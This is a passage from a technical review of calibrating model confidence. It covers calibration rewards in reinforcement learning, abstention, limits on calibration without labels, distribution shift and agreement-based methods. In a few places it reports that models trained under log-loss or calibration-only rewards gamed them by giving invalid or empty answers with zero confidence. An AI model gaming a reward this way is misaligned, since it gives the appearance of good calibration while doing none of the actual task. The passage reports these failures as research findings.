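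Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the confidence. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

By the same algebra as for the Brier score, its expected value is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so for any given answer the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36 and stating 1 gives 0.20. When $q = p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The reward therefore doesn't favor a worse answer just because the model can judge it more easily.

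Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. If the reward is correctness minus log loss, an answer with a 0.2 chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.2, earns 0.2 − 0.50, or about −0.30, on average. The model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns 0. This holds whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness lowers that threshold but can't remove the problem, because log loss has no upper limit.

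Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with log loss almost always gave the invalid answer, which left it with zero accuracy and perfect calibration. If every distribution was equally likely, this was the best policy under log loss, since even after five identical draws, the next draw has only a 60% chance of matching them. The model trained with squared error was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

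The failure didn't appear on HotpotQA, where training with log loss gave an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for squared error. Also on HotpotQA, a model rewarded only for calibration, with no correctness term, soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, using the method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Each question came with a set of paragraphs, but they had often removed one or both of those needed to answer it. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

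| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other six | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for right answers nearly always gave a confidence near 100%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA equaled its error rate, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, as measured by AUROC. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lost about one point of accuracy. It also did slightly better than a second model trained on graded answers to predict correctness.

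An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Results on individual datasets could also be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, the model rewarded only for right answers seemed well calibrated because it always claimed 85 to 100% confidence and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

Training on mathematics gave less clear results. RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematics problems from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier did equally well and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A version of RLCR that first trained the model to imitate written analyses of uncertainty matched that AUROC, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do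 this raised the accuracy to 49.8%.

Most of RLCR's benefit came from its reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that the model writes before stating its confidence. On HotpotQA, leaving out the analysis raised the ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained for right answers to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A single confidence score doesn't show what else the answer might be. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. For one patient's symptoms, for example, the model listed tuberculosis at 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.30 each. On a set of medical cases, the model gave more correct diagnoses per patient than sampling three separate answers from an RLCR model. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55%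 for the model trained to give one answer.

### Training for every threshold at once

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried Kalai and colleagues' stated penalties. For each training problem, they drew a threshold $t$ at random, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for an error at $t/(1-t)$. This failed because the model, Qwen3-4B, declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even when errors carried no penalty.

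They then had the model state a confidence $q$ and left the decision to a simple rule, which declines if $q$ is below $t$. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t - 1$ for declining, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Averaging over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives

$$\int_0^q (2c-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = (2c-1)q + q - q^2 = 2cq - q^2$$

This is Damani and colleagues' reward, since both formulas give $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. Training a model to state accurate confidence is therefore the same as training it for users with every possible tolerance for error, and each user can choose a threshold afterwards.

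Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on BeyondAIME, which has 100 very hard problems, and on SimpleQA. The critic in the table is a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict its reward, and here it was in effect an error predictor. The table reports calibration error as SmoothECE.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
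|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Calibration reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On the hard math problems, the small trained model ranked its answers by likely correctness much better than GPT-5 did, although it solved far fewer. The critic was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, and ordinary training on right answers already produces a critic.

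Wu and colleagues argue that the SimpleQA results prove that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The ranking carried over, as it did for the correctness predictors in the previous section, but a calibration error of 0.46 is very large for a model that is right 6% of the time. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about one half. In the abstract, Wu and colleagues describe this error as on par with those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini's was about the same, at 0.45, but Grok's was 0.31.

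### What limits calibration rewards

Calibration rewards, like other rewards, can reinforce only responses that the model already gives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before this training. Even their wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. If the model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that option's logit is

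$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $\bar u$ is the average over all options. A confidence that the model states once in a thousand responses therefore gets at most a thousandth of the push, however suitable it is.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still used only a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not rise during training. Yet their benchmark results show an AUROC of 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model, so the model learned to rank its answers despite its narrow range of confidences.

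Their remedy is to add a round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own grade, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. They then train on equal numbers of responses for each target, so the model gets used to stating the whole range of confidences. This cut the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks.

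Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, retested both methods and found larger drops in accuracy than the original papers reported. With Qwen2.5-7B, each method lowered accuracy on mathematics by about two points compared with rewarding only correct answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RLCR lowered it from 59.5% to 52.1%. Outside mathematics, RLCR's ECE was 0.20 to 0.28, depending on the model.

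Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state a confidence $r$ in its reasoning. The reward falls by $\lambda_1(q-r)^2$ if the answer is right and by $\lambda_2 r^2$ if it is wrong, with adjustable weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. This lowered the ECE outside mathematics to between 0.16 and 0.19 and recovered much of the lost accuracy. But honest confidence no longer earns the highest reward. With both weights at 1, a model whose answer has a 0.6 chance of being right earns most by stating 0.48. Some of the improvement may come from lowering all confidences, which helps an overconfident model but would harm one already calibrated.

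### Thresholds or trained abstention

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" instead of having it state its confidence. TruthRL, one such method, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this teaches a model when to decline or just makes it better at answering.

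A model trained to abstain has one fixed coverage, so they compared it with the original model at the same coverage, using a confidence threshold to withhold answers. They split selective risk at coverage $\phi$ into three parts:

$$R = \frac{r_0}{\phi} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 20 answers, 16 of them wrong. That leaves 24 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 0.30. If training also corrects four of the remaining errors, the risk falls to 0.25, although $G_{\text{dis}}$ is still 0.80.

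The experiments covered three models and three sets of factual questions. When the threshold was based on the probability of the answer's tokens, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. When it was based on how closely sampled answers agreed in meaning, 84.6% were wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from better answers, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of about 0.05.

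Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy, then used a probe fitted to graded answers to decide which answers to withhold. At matched coverage, this approach's average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other abstention methods. The comparison with TruthRL is close, since the simpler approach did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, and 27 fair coin tosses would give at least 17 heads about one time in eight. The simpler approach also lets users choose how often the model answers by moving the threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for declining.

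## What can be proved about calibration without labels?

Almost every method described so far uses labels, grades or rewards at some stage to calibrate a model. A short proof shows why it is hard to calibrate a model without them. An engineer who knows something about how the labels arise can sometimes calibrate a model on new inputs without labelling any of them, but the calibration is only as reliable as that knowledge.

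### Two worlds

Suppose some procedure assigns a confidence to each prediction that a trained classifier makes on a set of unlabelled inputs. The procedure can use the softmax outputs, the network's internal activations, the agreement between fifty sampled answers, or labelled examples from elsewhere. Now consider a world A in which every prediction on the unlabelled inputs is right, and a world B in which every one is wrong.

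The classifier and the inputs are the same in both worlds, so the procedure produces the same confidences. Call their average $\bar c$. In world A the accuracy is 1 at every level of confidence, so the calibration error is $1-\bar c$. In world B the accuracy is 0 and the error is $\bar c$. The two errors add up to 1, so the error is at least 1/2 in at least one of the worlds.

Without labels, no procedure can guarantee an error below 1/2, and always predicting 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 1/2. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a version of this result for language models that grade answers, with an error of at least 1/4. The pair of worlds above raises this lower bound to 1/2.

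The same problem arises on a smaller scale in less far-fetched worlds than World B. Suppose an engineer knows that the accuracy on the new inputs lies between 0.7 and 0.9. By the same calculation, the calibration error is at least 0.1 in one of the two extreme cases, and reporting 0.8 confidence on every input achieves this minimum. Assumptions that narrow the range of possible accuracies lower the minimum.

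The proof also requires that both worlds be possible. That fails for arithmetic, since 17 × 24 can only be 408, and a program that multiplies can check a model's answer without a human label. But the result of that check depends on whether the answer was right, so it is itself a signal of correctness.

### When the labelled data settle the answer

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) ask when it is possible to determine a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels for that data. They assume complete knowledge of the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source data, $p_s(x, y)$, and of the distribution of inputs in the new (target) data, $p_t(x)$. Only $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given a target input, is unknown.

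They prove that, with no restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the known distributions and the assumptions together leave just one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$. Anyone who knows $p_t(y \mid x)$ can calculate the accuracy. If two versions of $p_t(y \mid x)$ remain possible and there are two classes, consider a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever the first version gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and class 1 wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first version, but the known distributions are the same under both, so they can't determine its accuracy.

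A method that works for any classifier needs enough information to find the best possible predictor. That much information may be unnecessary for one particular classifier, because the differences between two versions might cancel out and leave a single possible accuracy.

Two common assumptions provide that information:

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change but the labelling doesn't, so $p_t(y \mid x) = p_s(y \mid x)$. The target inputs must also be of kinds that occur in the source data.
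- **Label shift.** The classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class stay the same, so $p_t(x \mid y) = p_s(x \mid y)$. The target data can't contain new classes.

Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can work under every kind of shift, because these two assumptions can give different answers from identical data. They state that in their example, which uses two overlapping bell curves, the two answers differ for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, because the derivation has a wrong sign. If the source classes are equally common and the classifier splits the curves halfway, its error rate is the same under both assumptions. The conclusion still holds, since most other classifiers get two different error rates.

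Labels of unknown quality can also leave the calibration error undetermined. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) constructs two cases that would produce the same data when the labels come from a single annotator with an unknown error rate. The calibration error is 1/8 in one case and 5/32 in the other.

### A clinic in two seasons

Label shift is a natural assumption in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give the example of a model trained in ordinary conditions and then used during a pandemic. They show that label shift damages calibration and that reweighting the old labelled data can repair it.

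Suppose a clinic labels 1,000 patients in winter, half of whom have flu. Fever occurs in 90% of the flu patients and 30% of the others. A model that sees only whether a patient has a fever predicts flu with a confidence of 0.75 for patients with a fever and no flu with a confidence of 0.875 for those without, so it is perfectly calibrated on these patients.

In spring, 1,000 new patients arrive, and 360 have a fever. Nobody has tested them for flu. Under label shift, the share with flu, $\pi$, must satisfy

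$$0.9\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi) = 0.36$$

so $\pi = 0.1$. Flu has gone from 50% of patients to 10%, and the clinic gives each winter flu patient a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The other patients went from 50% to 90% and get a weight of 1.8.

| | Winter: flu | Winter: no flu | Share with flu | Reweighted: flu | Reweighted: no flu | Share with flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 450 | 150 | 0.75 | 90 | 270 | 0.25 |
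| No fever | 50 | 350 | 0.125 | 10 | 630 | 0.016 |

The clinic has therefore found, without using any spring labels, that a spring patient with a fever has a 25% chance of flu, not 75%. It has also found that without the correction, the model's ECE in spring would be 0.25 and its accuracy 0.72.

The same 360 fevers are also consistent with covariate shift. In that case, 75% of feverish patients still have flu, as in winter, and the model is still perfectly calibrated, with an accuracy of 0.83. The clinic can't determine from the spring data which explanation is right. If only 200 patients had a fever, it could rule out label shift, because any mixture of the two groups has a fever rate of at least 30%.

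The calculation also depends on how well the symptom separates the classes. Solving for $\pi$ means dividing by the difference between the two fever rates, here 0.6. If the rates were 0.35 and 0.30, dividing by 0.05 would multiply any error in the observed rate by 20, and if they were equal, the equation would have no unique solution. The usual methods extend this calculation to many classes by using a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others.

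In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) use such weights to estimate the calibration error itself. They trained image classifiers on data in which the rarest class had a tenth as many examples as the most common one, then tested them on balanced data. Their estimates were close to the true calibration errors, and got closer when they used the true class proportions instead of estimated ones.

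Covariate shift can also require reweighting, even though the labelling hasn't changed. Consider the constant forecaster from the first section, who gave all hundred photographs a confidence of 0.74. It was calibrated because sixty of them came from a group with an accuracy of 0.80 and forty from a group with 0.65. If the new photographs are 20% from the easier group and 80% from the harder one, accuracy falls to 0.68. Weighting the old photographs by 0.2/0.6 and 0.8/0.4 gives the same 0.68. Afrin and Shihab state the general rule, for any loss $\ell$ on the confidence $q$ and the outcome $y$:

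$$E_t[\ell(q, y)] = E_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\ell(q, y)\right]$$

An engineer who knew the exact weights could find the best temperature for the target by fitting it to the reweighted source data. If some target inputs are of a kind absent from the source data, their weights have a zero denominator and the rule fails.

None of this removes the need for labels. The clinic gets its spring probabilities from 1,000 winter diagnoses and uses the assumption only to apply those diagnoses to spring.

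### A Bayesian who expects to be calibrated

Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* studies the relation between calibration and feedback using a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the next day whether it rained. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts follow from one probability distribution over every possible sequence of weather, updated after each outcome.

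Pick out some of the days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew at the time, such as "days with a forecast near 30%". After $k$ days, let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast on the chosen days and $p_k$ the share of them on which it rained. Dawid proves that if the rule keeps choosing days, then

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

with probability one. The reason is that each day's forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome given everything so far. The differences between outcomes and forecasts therefore average out.

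But "with probability one" refers to the forecaster's own distribution. A forecaster who is certain that it rains on 90% of days, independently of the past, will say 0.9 every day and expect to be calibrated. If it rains on only half the days, the forecaster will still say 0.9. Dawid presents this as a problem for the theory, because a coherent forecaster must ignore any evidence of being miscalibrated, however strong.

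A forecaster who considers more possibilities does better. Suppose the forecaster believes that it rains with the same unknown probability each day and considers every value equally likely at first. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, the forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, or 0.70 after 70 rainy days in 100. If the belief is right, the forecasts become calibrated, because the forecaster allowed for the true probability from the start. If rainy and dry days alternate instead, the forecasts approach 0.5. They are calibrated overall but wrong on the days after rain, when it never rains.

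Feedback also reduces the calibration error that a Bayesian expects. If a Bayesian gives each of the two worlds a probability of one half, then without labels the right confidence in every prediction is 0.5, and the Bayesian knows that the calibration error will be 1/2. With feedback, the first label reveals which world it is, and every later confidence is exactly right.

### An ignorant forecaster who becomes calibrated

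Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, prove something close to the reverse of Dawid's theorem. A forecaster who knows and assumes nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of rainy and dry days by seeing each outcome. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

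The forecaster has to randomise. Otherwise, an opponent who controls the weather and can predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry the rest of the time. Each forecast would then differ by at least 1/2 from the frequency of rain on the days it was given. In the theorem, the opponent can see all past forecasts but not the random draw that decides today's.

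Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and this opponent:

1. Allow only $N$ evenly spaced forecasts, such as 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 for $N = 10$.
2. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest allowed forecast.
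3. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the calibration error. Over $T$ days, chance adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ on average, which is also $1/(2N)$ once $T$ reaches $N^3$. The expected error is then at most $1/N$.
4. So for every strategy of the opponent, some reply keeps the error below $1/N$. The minimax theorem, a basic result about finite games, says that a single randomised strategy must then do so against every opponent.

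Reaching an expected error of 0.1 takes at most 1,000 days, and reaching 0.01 takes at most a million. The proof shows that the strategy exists without constructing it, but other researchers have since given explicit strategies.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that the test can't distinguish this forecaster from one who knows the true chance of rain every day. If dry and rainy days alternate, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is as well calibrated as one who predicts every day correctly. The Brier score, which is a proper score, is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second, so it shows which forecaster is better. Without a better forecaster for comparison, though, a score of 0.25 doesn't show whether the first forecaster is ignorant or the weather is unpredictable.

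Dawid's forecaster has a complete theory of the weather but is guaranteed to be calibrated only if that theory is true. Foster and Vohra's forecaster is guaranteed to be calibrated without any theory, but it needs to see every outcome. Calibration therefore doesn't require knowledge of the subject, and a forecaster's confidence in its own calibration isn't evidence that it is calibrated. Foster and Vohra's guarantee depends on the outcomes, each of which is a signal of correctness, and without them the two-worlds argument applies again.

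### Real data have no opponent

These proofs consider every possible labelling, including absurd ones. Real labels aren't chosen to make a classifier fail, and a network that was right on 90% of last month's images will not be wrong on all of this month's. A reasonable person might accept the proofs and still expect confidence to fall by roughly as much as accuracy when conditions change.

That is an empirical question. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, testing the accuracy and calibration of many kinds of classifier on shifted data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises the results as showing that corrections fitted after training fell short under shift, while ensembles stayed calibrated.

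Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, published a test in October 2026 with shifts that engineers actually face. The models predict a number and give an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The seven datasets include the strength of concrete, the output of a power plant and the readings of a street air-quality sensor. Lawal and colleagues tuned 12 methods on source data only, with five repetitions, and tested them at three levels:

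- **No shift.** Training and test examples come from a random split.
- **Soft shift.** The test examples lean towards one end of a physical variable such as temperature, but still overlap with the training examples.
- **Hard shift.** On five datasets, the test examples lie entirely outside the training range, as when a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old has to predict the strength of older concrete. On the other two, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, for instance because a jet engine develops a new kind of fault.

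The table gives the share of true values that fell inside the intervals, averaged over the datasets, for five of the methods. The last column gives the intervals' average width under hard shift, as a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost (decision trees that predict a bell curve) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Conformal intervals of constant width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
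| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Reweighted conformal, where it gives an interval | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Without shift, the conformal methods met their coverage guarantee on every dataset, with at least 94.6% of true values inside the intervals. Soft shift lowered coverage modestly on average, though most methods did 5 to 10 percentage points worse in their worst subgroup. Under hard shift, intervals from the 11 methods that always give one contained only 40 to 75% of true values.

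Tree-based models fail here because they predict a constant beyond the edge of their training data. Two of them, trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing, still predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, where the true average was 25.4, and their intervals contained almost none of the true values. A Gaussian process, whose intervals widen with distance from the training data, captured every value on a set of ship-engine data, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. The ensemble's intervals were far too narrow, but they were still wider where its errors were larger, so they partly preserved the ranking of its predictions by error.

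The reweighted method assumes covariate shift and gives no finite interval when its labelled data contain too little information about an input. Under hard shift it declined 85% of inputs on average, and 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation, which is the right response because no labelled example resembles those inputs. On the concrete dataset, however, it answered 3% of the time, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value. On the two datasets where the relation between inputs and outputs had changed, its guarantee no longer held, yet 97% and 95% of the intervals it gave contained the true value. A method can still work when its guarantee is invalid, but nobody can know in advance whether it will.

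Lawal and colleagues also could not find the best settings from source data. Improvements on source data predicted improvements under no shift and soft shift, but under hard shift the correlation was 0.04.

### Classifiers under shift

Classifiers have similar trouble. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of satellite images (not the language-model paper with the same short title mentioned earlier), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of 16 frozen image networks and then simulated cloud and sensor faults. On two of the datasets, average ECE rose from about 0.02 on clean images to 0.25 under fairly heavy cloud for networks pretrained on everyday photographs, and to 0.44 for those pretrained on satellite images. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles counteracted this. A classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled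 it on clean images. At the heaviest cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the classifiers were still so confident that a confidence threshold withheld almost none of their answers.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a case close to world B. A probe on a frozen video model estimates whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark, where only 14% of its decisions were right. Choosing a new threshold with labels from that benchmark raised its accuracy to 87%. The two accuracies add up to about 100%, as one would expect if the probe gave nearly every video the same verdict and the new threshold reversed it. Reweighting for label shift can't help in that case, because a verdict that never varies is equally common whether or not the model has seen enough.

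Some shifts do less harm. The newer image networks that Hekler and colleagues tested became better calibrated on a newly collected test set because they had originally been underconfident. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a training method that had lower ECE than most of the methods it was compared with at every level of image corruption. These results show that training affects how well calibration holds up under shift, but they don't provide a way to tell without labels whether it has held up under a particular shift.

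A few labels from the new data can help more than many from the old. Afrin and Shihab had 13 language models judge how likely an answer was to be correct, on eight kinds of task from mathematics to summarising. They fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, in 1,176 combinations of judging model, answers and tasks. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of cases, while a temperature fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. The new labels may not explain the whole difference, because the methods also differed, and a single temperature is harder to overfit than Platt scaling's two parameters.

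## How do methods without correctness labels work?

Methods without correctness labels use another signal instead, such as agreement between several outputs, the probabilities of a base model, or the model's judgement of its own answer. By the two-worlds argument, none of these substitutes can guarantee calibration by itself. Each method relies on its substitute tracking correctness, and labels have often been used earlier to train the model or choose the method's settings.

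### Disagreement between two networks

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained a network twice on the same labelled images, changing only the random starting weights. They found that the share of new images on which the two networks' predictions differ, which can be measured without labels, is close to each network's error rate. This is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 30% of images could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make all their mistakes on different images and disagree on 60%.

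For pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the average error rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement between the two networks was 30.7%. When the two networks also trained on different photographs, the average error rate was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%.

The proof is short for two classes. Imagine training the network a very large number of times, and let $q$ be the share of these runs that call a given photograph a cat. This share serves as the confidence of an ensemble. Among all photographs with the same $q$, two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability

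$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

If the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of these photographs actually show cats. A run misclassifies a cat with probability $1-q$ and a dog with probability $q$, so its average error rate is also $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$. The two rates are equal for every $q$, so they are equal overall.

Suppose that for each of a hundred photographs, 80% of runs predict "cat". Any two runs disagree on 32 of them, on average. If 80 of the photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, the average run also makes 32 mistakes. If all hundred show cats it makes 20, and if all show dogs it makes 80, but the disagreement stays at 32. The equality between disagreement and error therefore depends on the ensemble being calibrated on the new images.

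Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the method circular, because checking the ensemble's calibration on new images requires labels for those images, and anyone who has the labels can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the note. Kirsch and Gal also show that the disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities imply, so the theorem applies equally to a single network with softmax outputs. The theorem compares two averages, much like the quick check of average confidence against accuracy.

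Researchers tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the CIFAR-10 test images and a collection that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the second collection. Yet the gap between disagreement and error levelled off, which the calibration measures don't explain. Estimating error from disagreement may therefore work in more cases than the theorem justifies.

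Disagreement doesn't always match error. Jiang and colleagues tested pretrained networks on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, training on one style and testing on the others. Disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of styles, but not when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. All these networks had learned from labels, and the ensemble's calibration presumably came from that training. Disagreement relies on that calibration, which carries over to new images only as far as they resemble the training images.

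### Agreement between sampled answers

A language model can produce different answers to the same question, so there is no need to train it twice. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups sampled answers by meaning, as semantic confidence does, but measures how spread out all the groups are:

$$H = -\sum_m s_m \log s_m$$

Here $s_m$ is the share of answers with meaning $m$. Two answers count as having the same meaning if a second language model classifies each as implying the other. In the earlier example, with shares of 0.7 for Paris, 0.2 for Rome and 0.1 for Berlin, the entropy is 0.80. If every answer meant Paris, the entropy would be zero.

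Entropy ranks answers but doesn't give a probability, so researchers have to choose how to convert it into one. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rescaled entropy to run from 0 to 1 and tested three post-trained models on TriviaQA. The ECE was between 0.19 and 0.36, about as bad as with the models' average token probabilities. The high ECE may be due more to the rescaling than to how entropy ranked the answers.

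Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, get probabilities from agreement more directly, and with far fewer samples:

1. Sample two responses to each unlabelled question and record whether their final answers agree.
2. Give the first response a score. This can be its average token probability, or the output of a small classifier trained to predict agreement from the model's internal state.
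3. On questions not used to train the score, fit a rising staircase from scores to agreement rates, using isotonic regression.
4. In use, generate one response, compute its score and read the confidence off the staircase.

An answer's consistency is the chance that another response agrees with it. Comparing the answer with one other response gives a 0 or a 1, and the expected value of that result is the consistency. The share of agreements among many questions with similar scores therefore estimates their average consistency, even though each question's consistency remains unknown. Correctness labels work the same way when an engineer uses them to fit a correction.

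The main experiment covered nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions, in 36 combinations. These are the averages:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Binary agreement, token probability as score | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Binary agreement, trained classifier as score | 0.083 | 0.685 |
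| Agreement with 100 further responses | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Same two-stage procedure with correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |

It is surprising that predicted agreement is better calibrated than agreement measured with 100 responses. A likely reason is that the prediction distinguishes less between questions, so overconfidence on some cancels underconfidence on others that get the same score, as happens inside a wide bin. Measured agreement ranks answers far better by AUROC, which fits this explanation.

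Zollo and colleagues prove that their confidence $C$ becomes calibrated to consistency as the number of unlabelled questions grows, whatever score they start with. The bound shrinks very slowly and is not tight for the few hundred questions they used. More importantly, consistency isn't correctness. With $S$ for an answer's consistency and $Z$ equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong,

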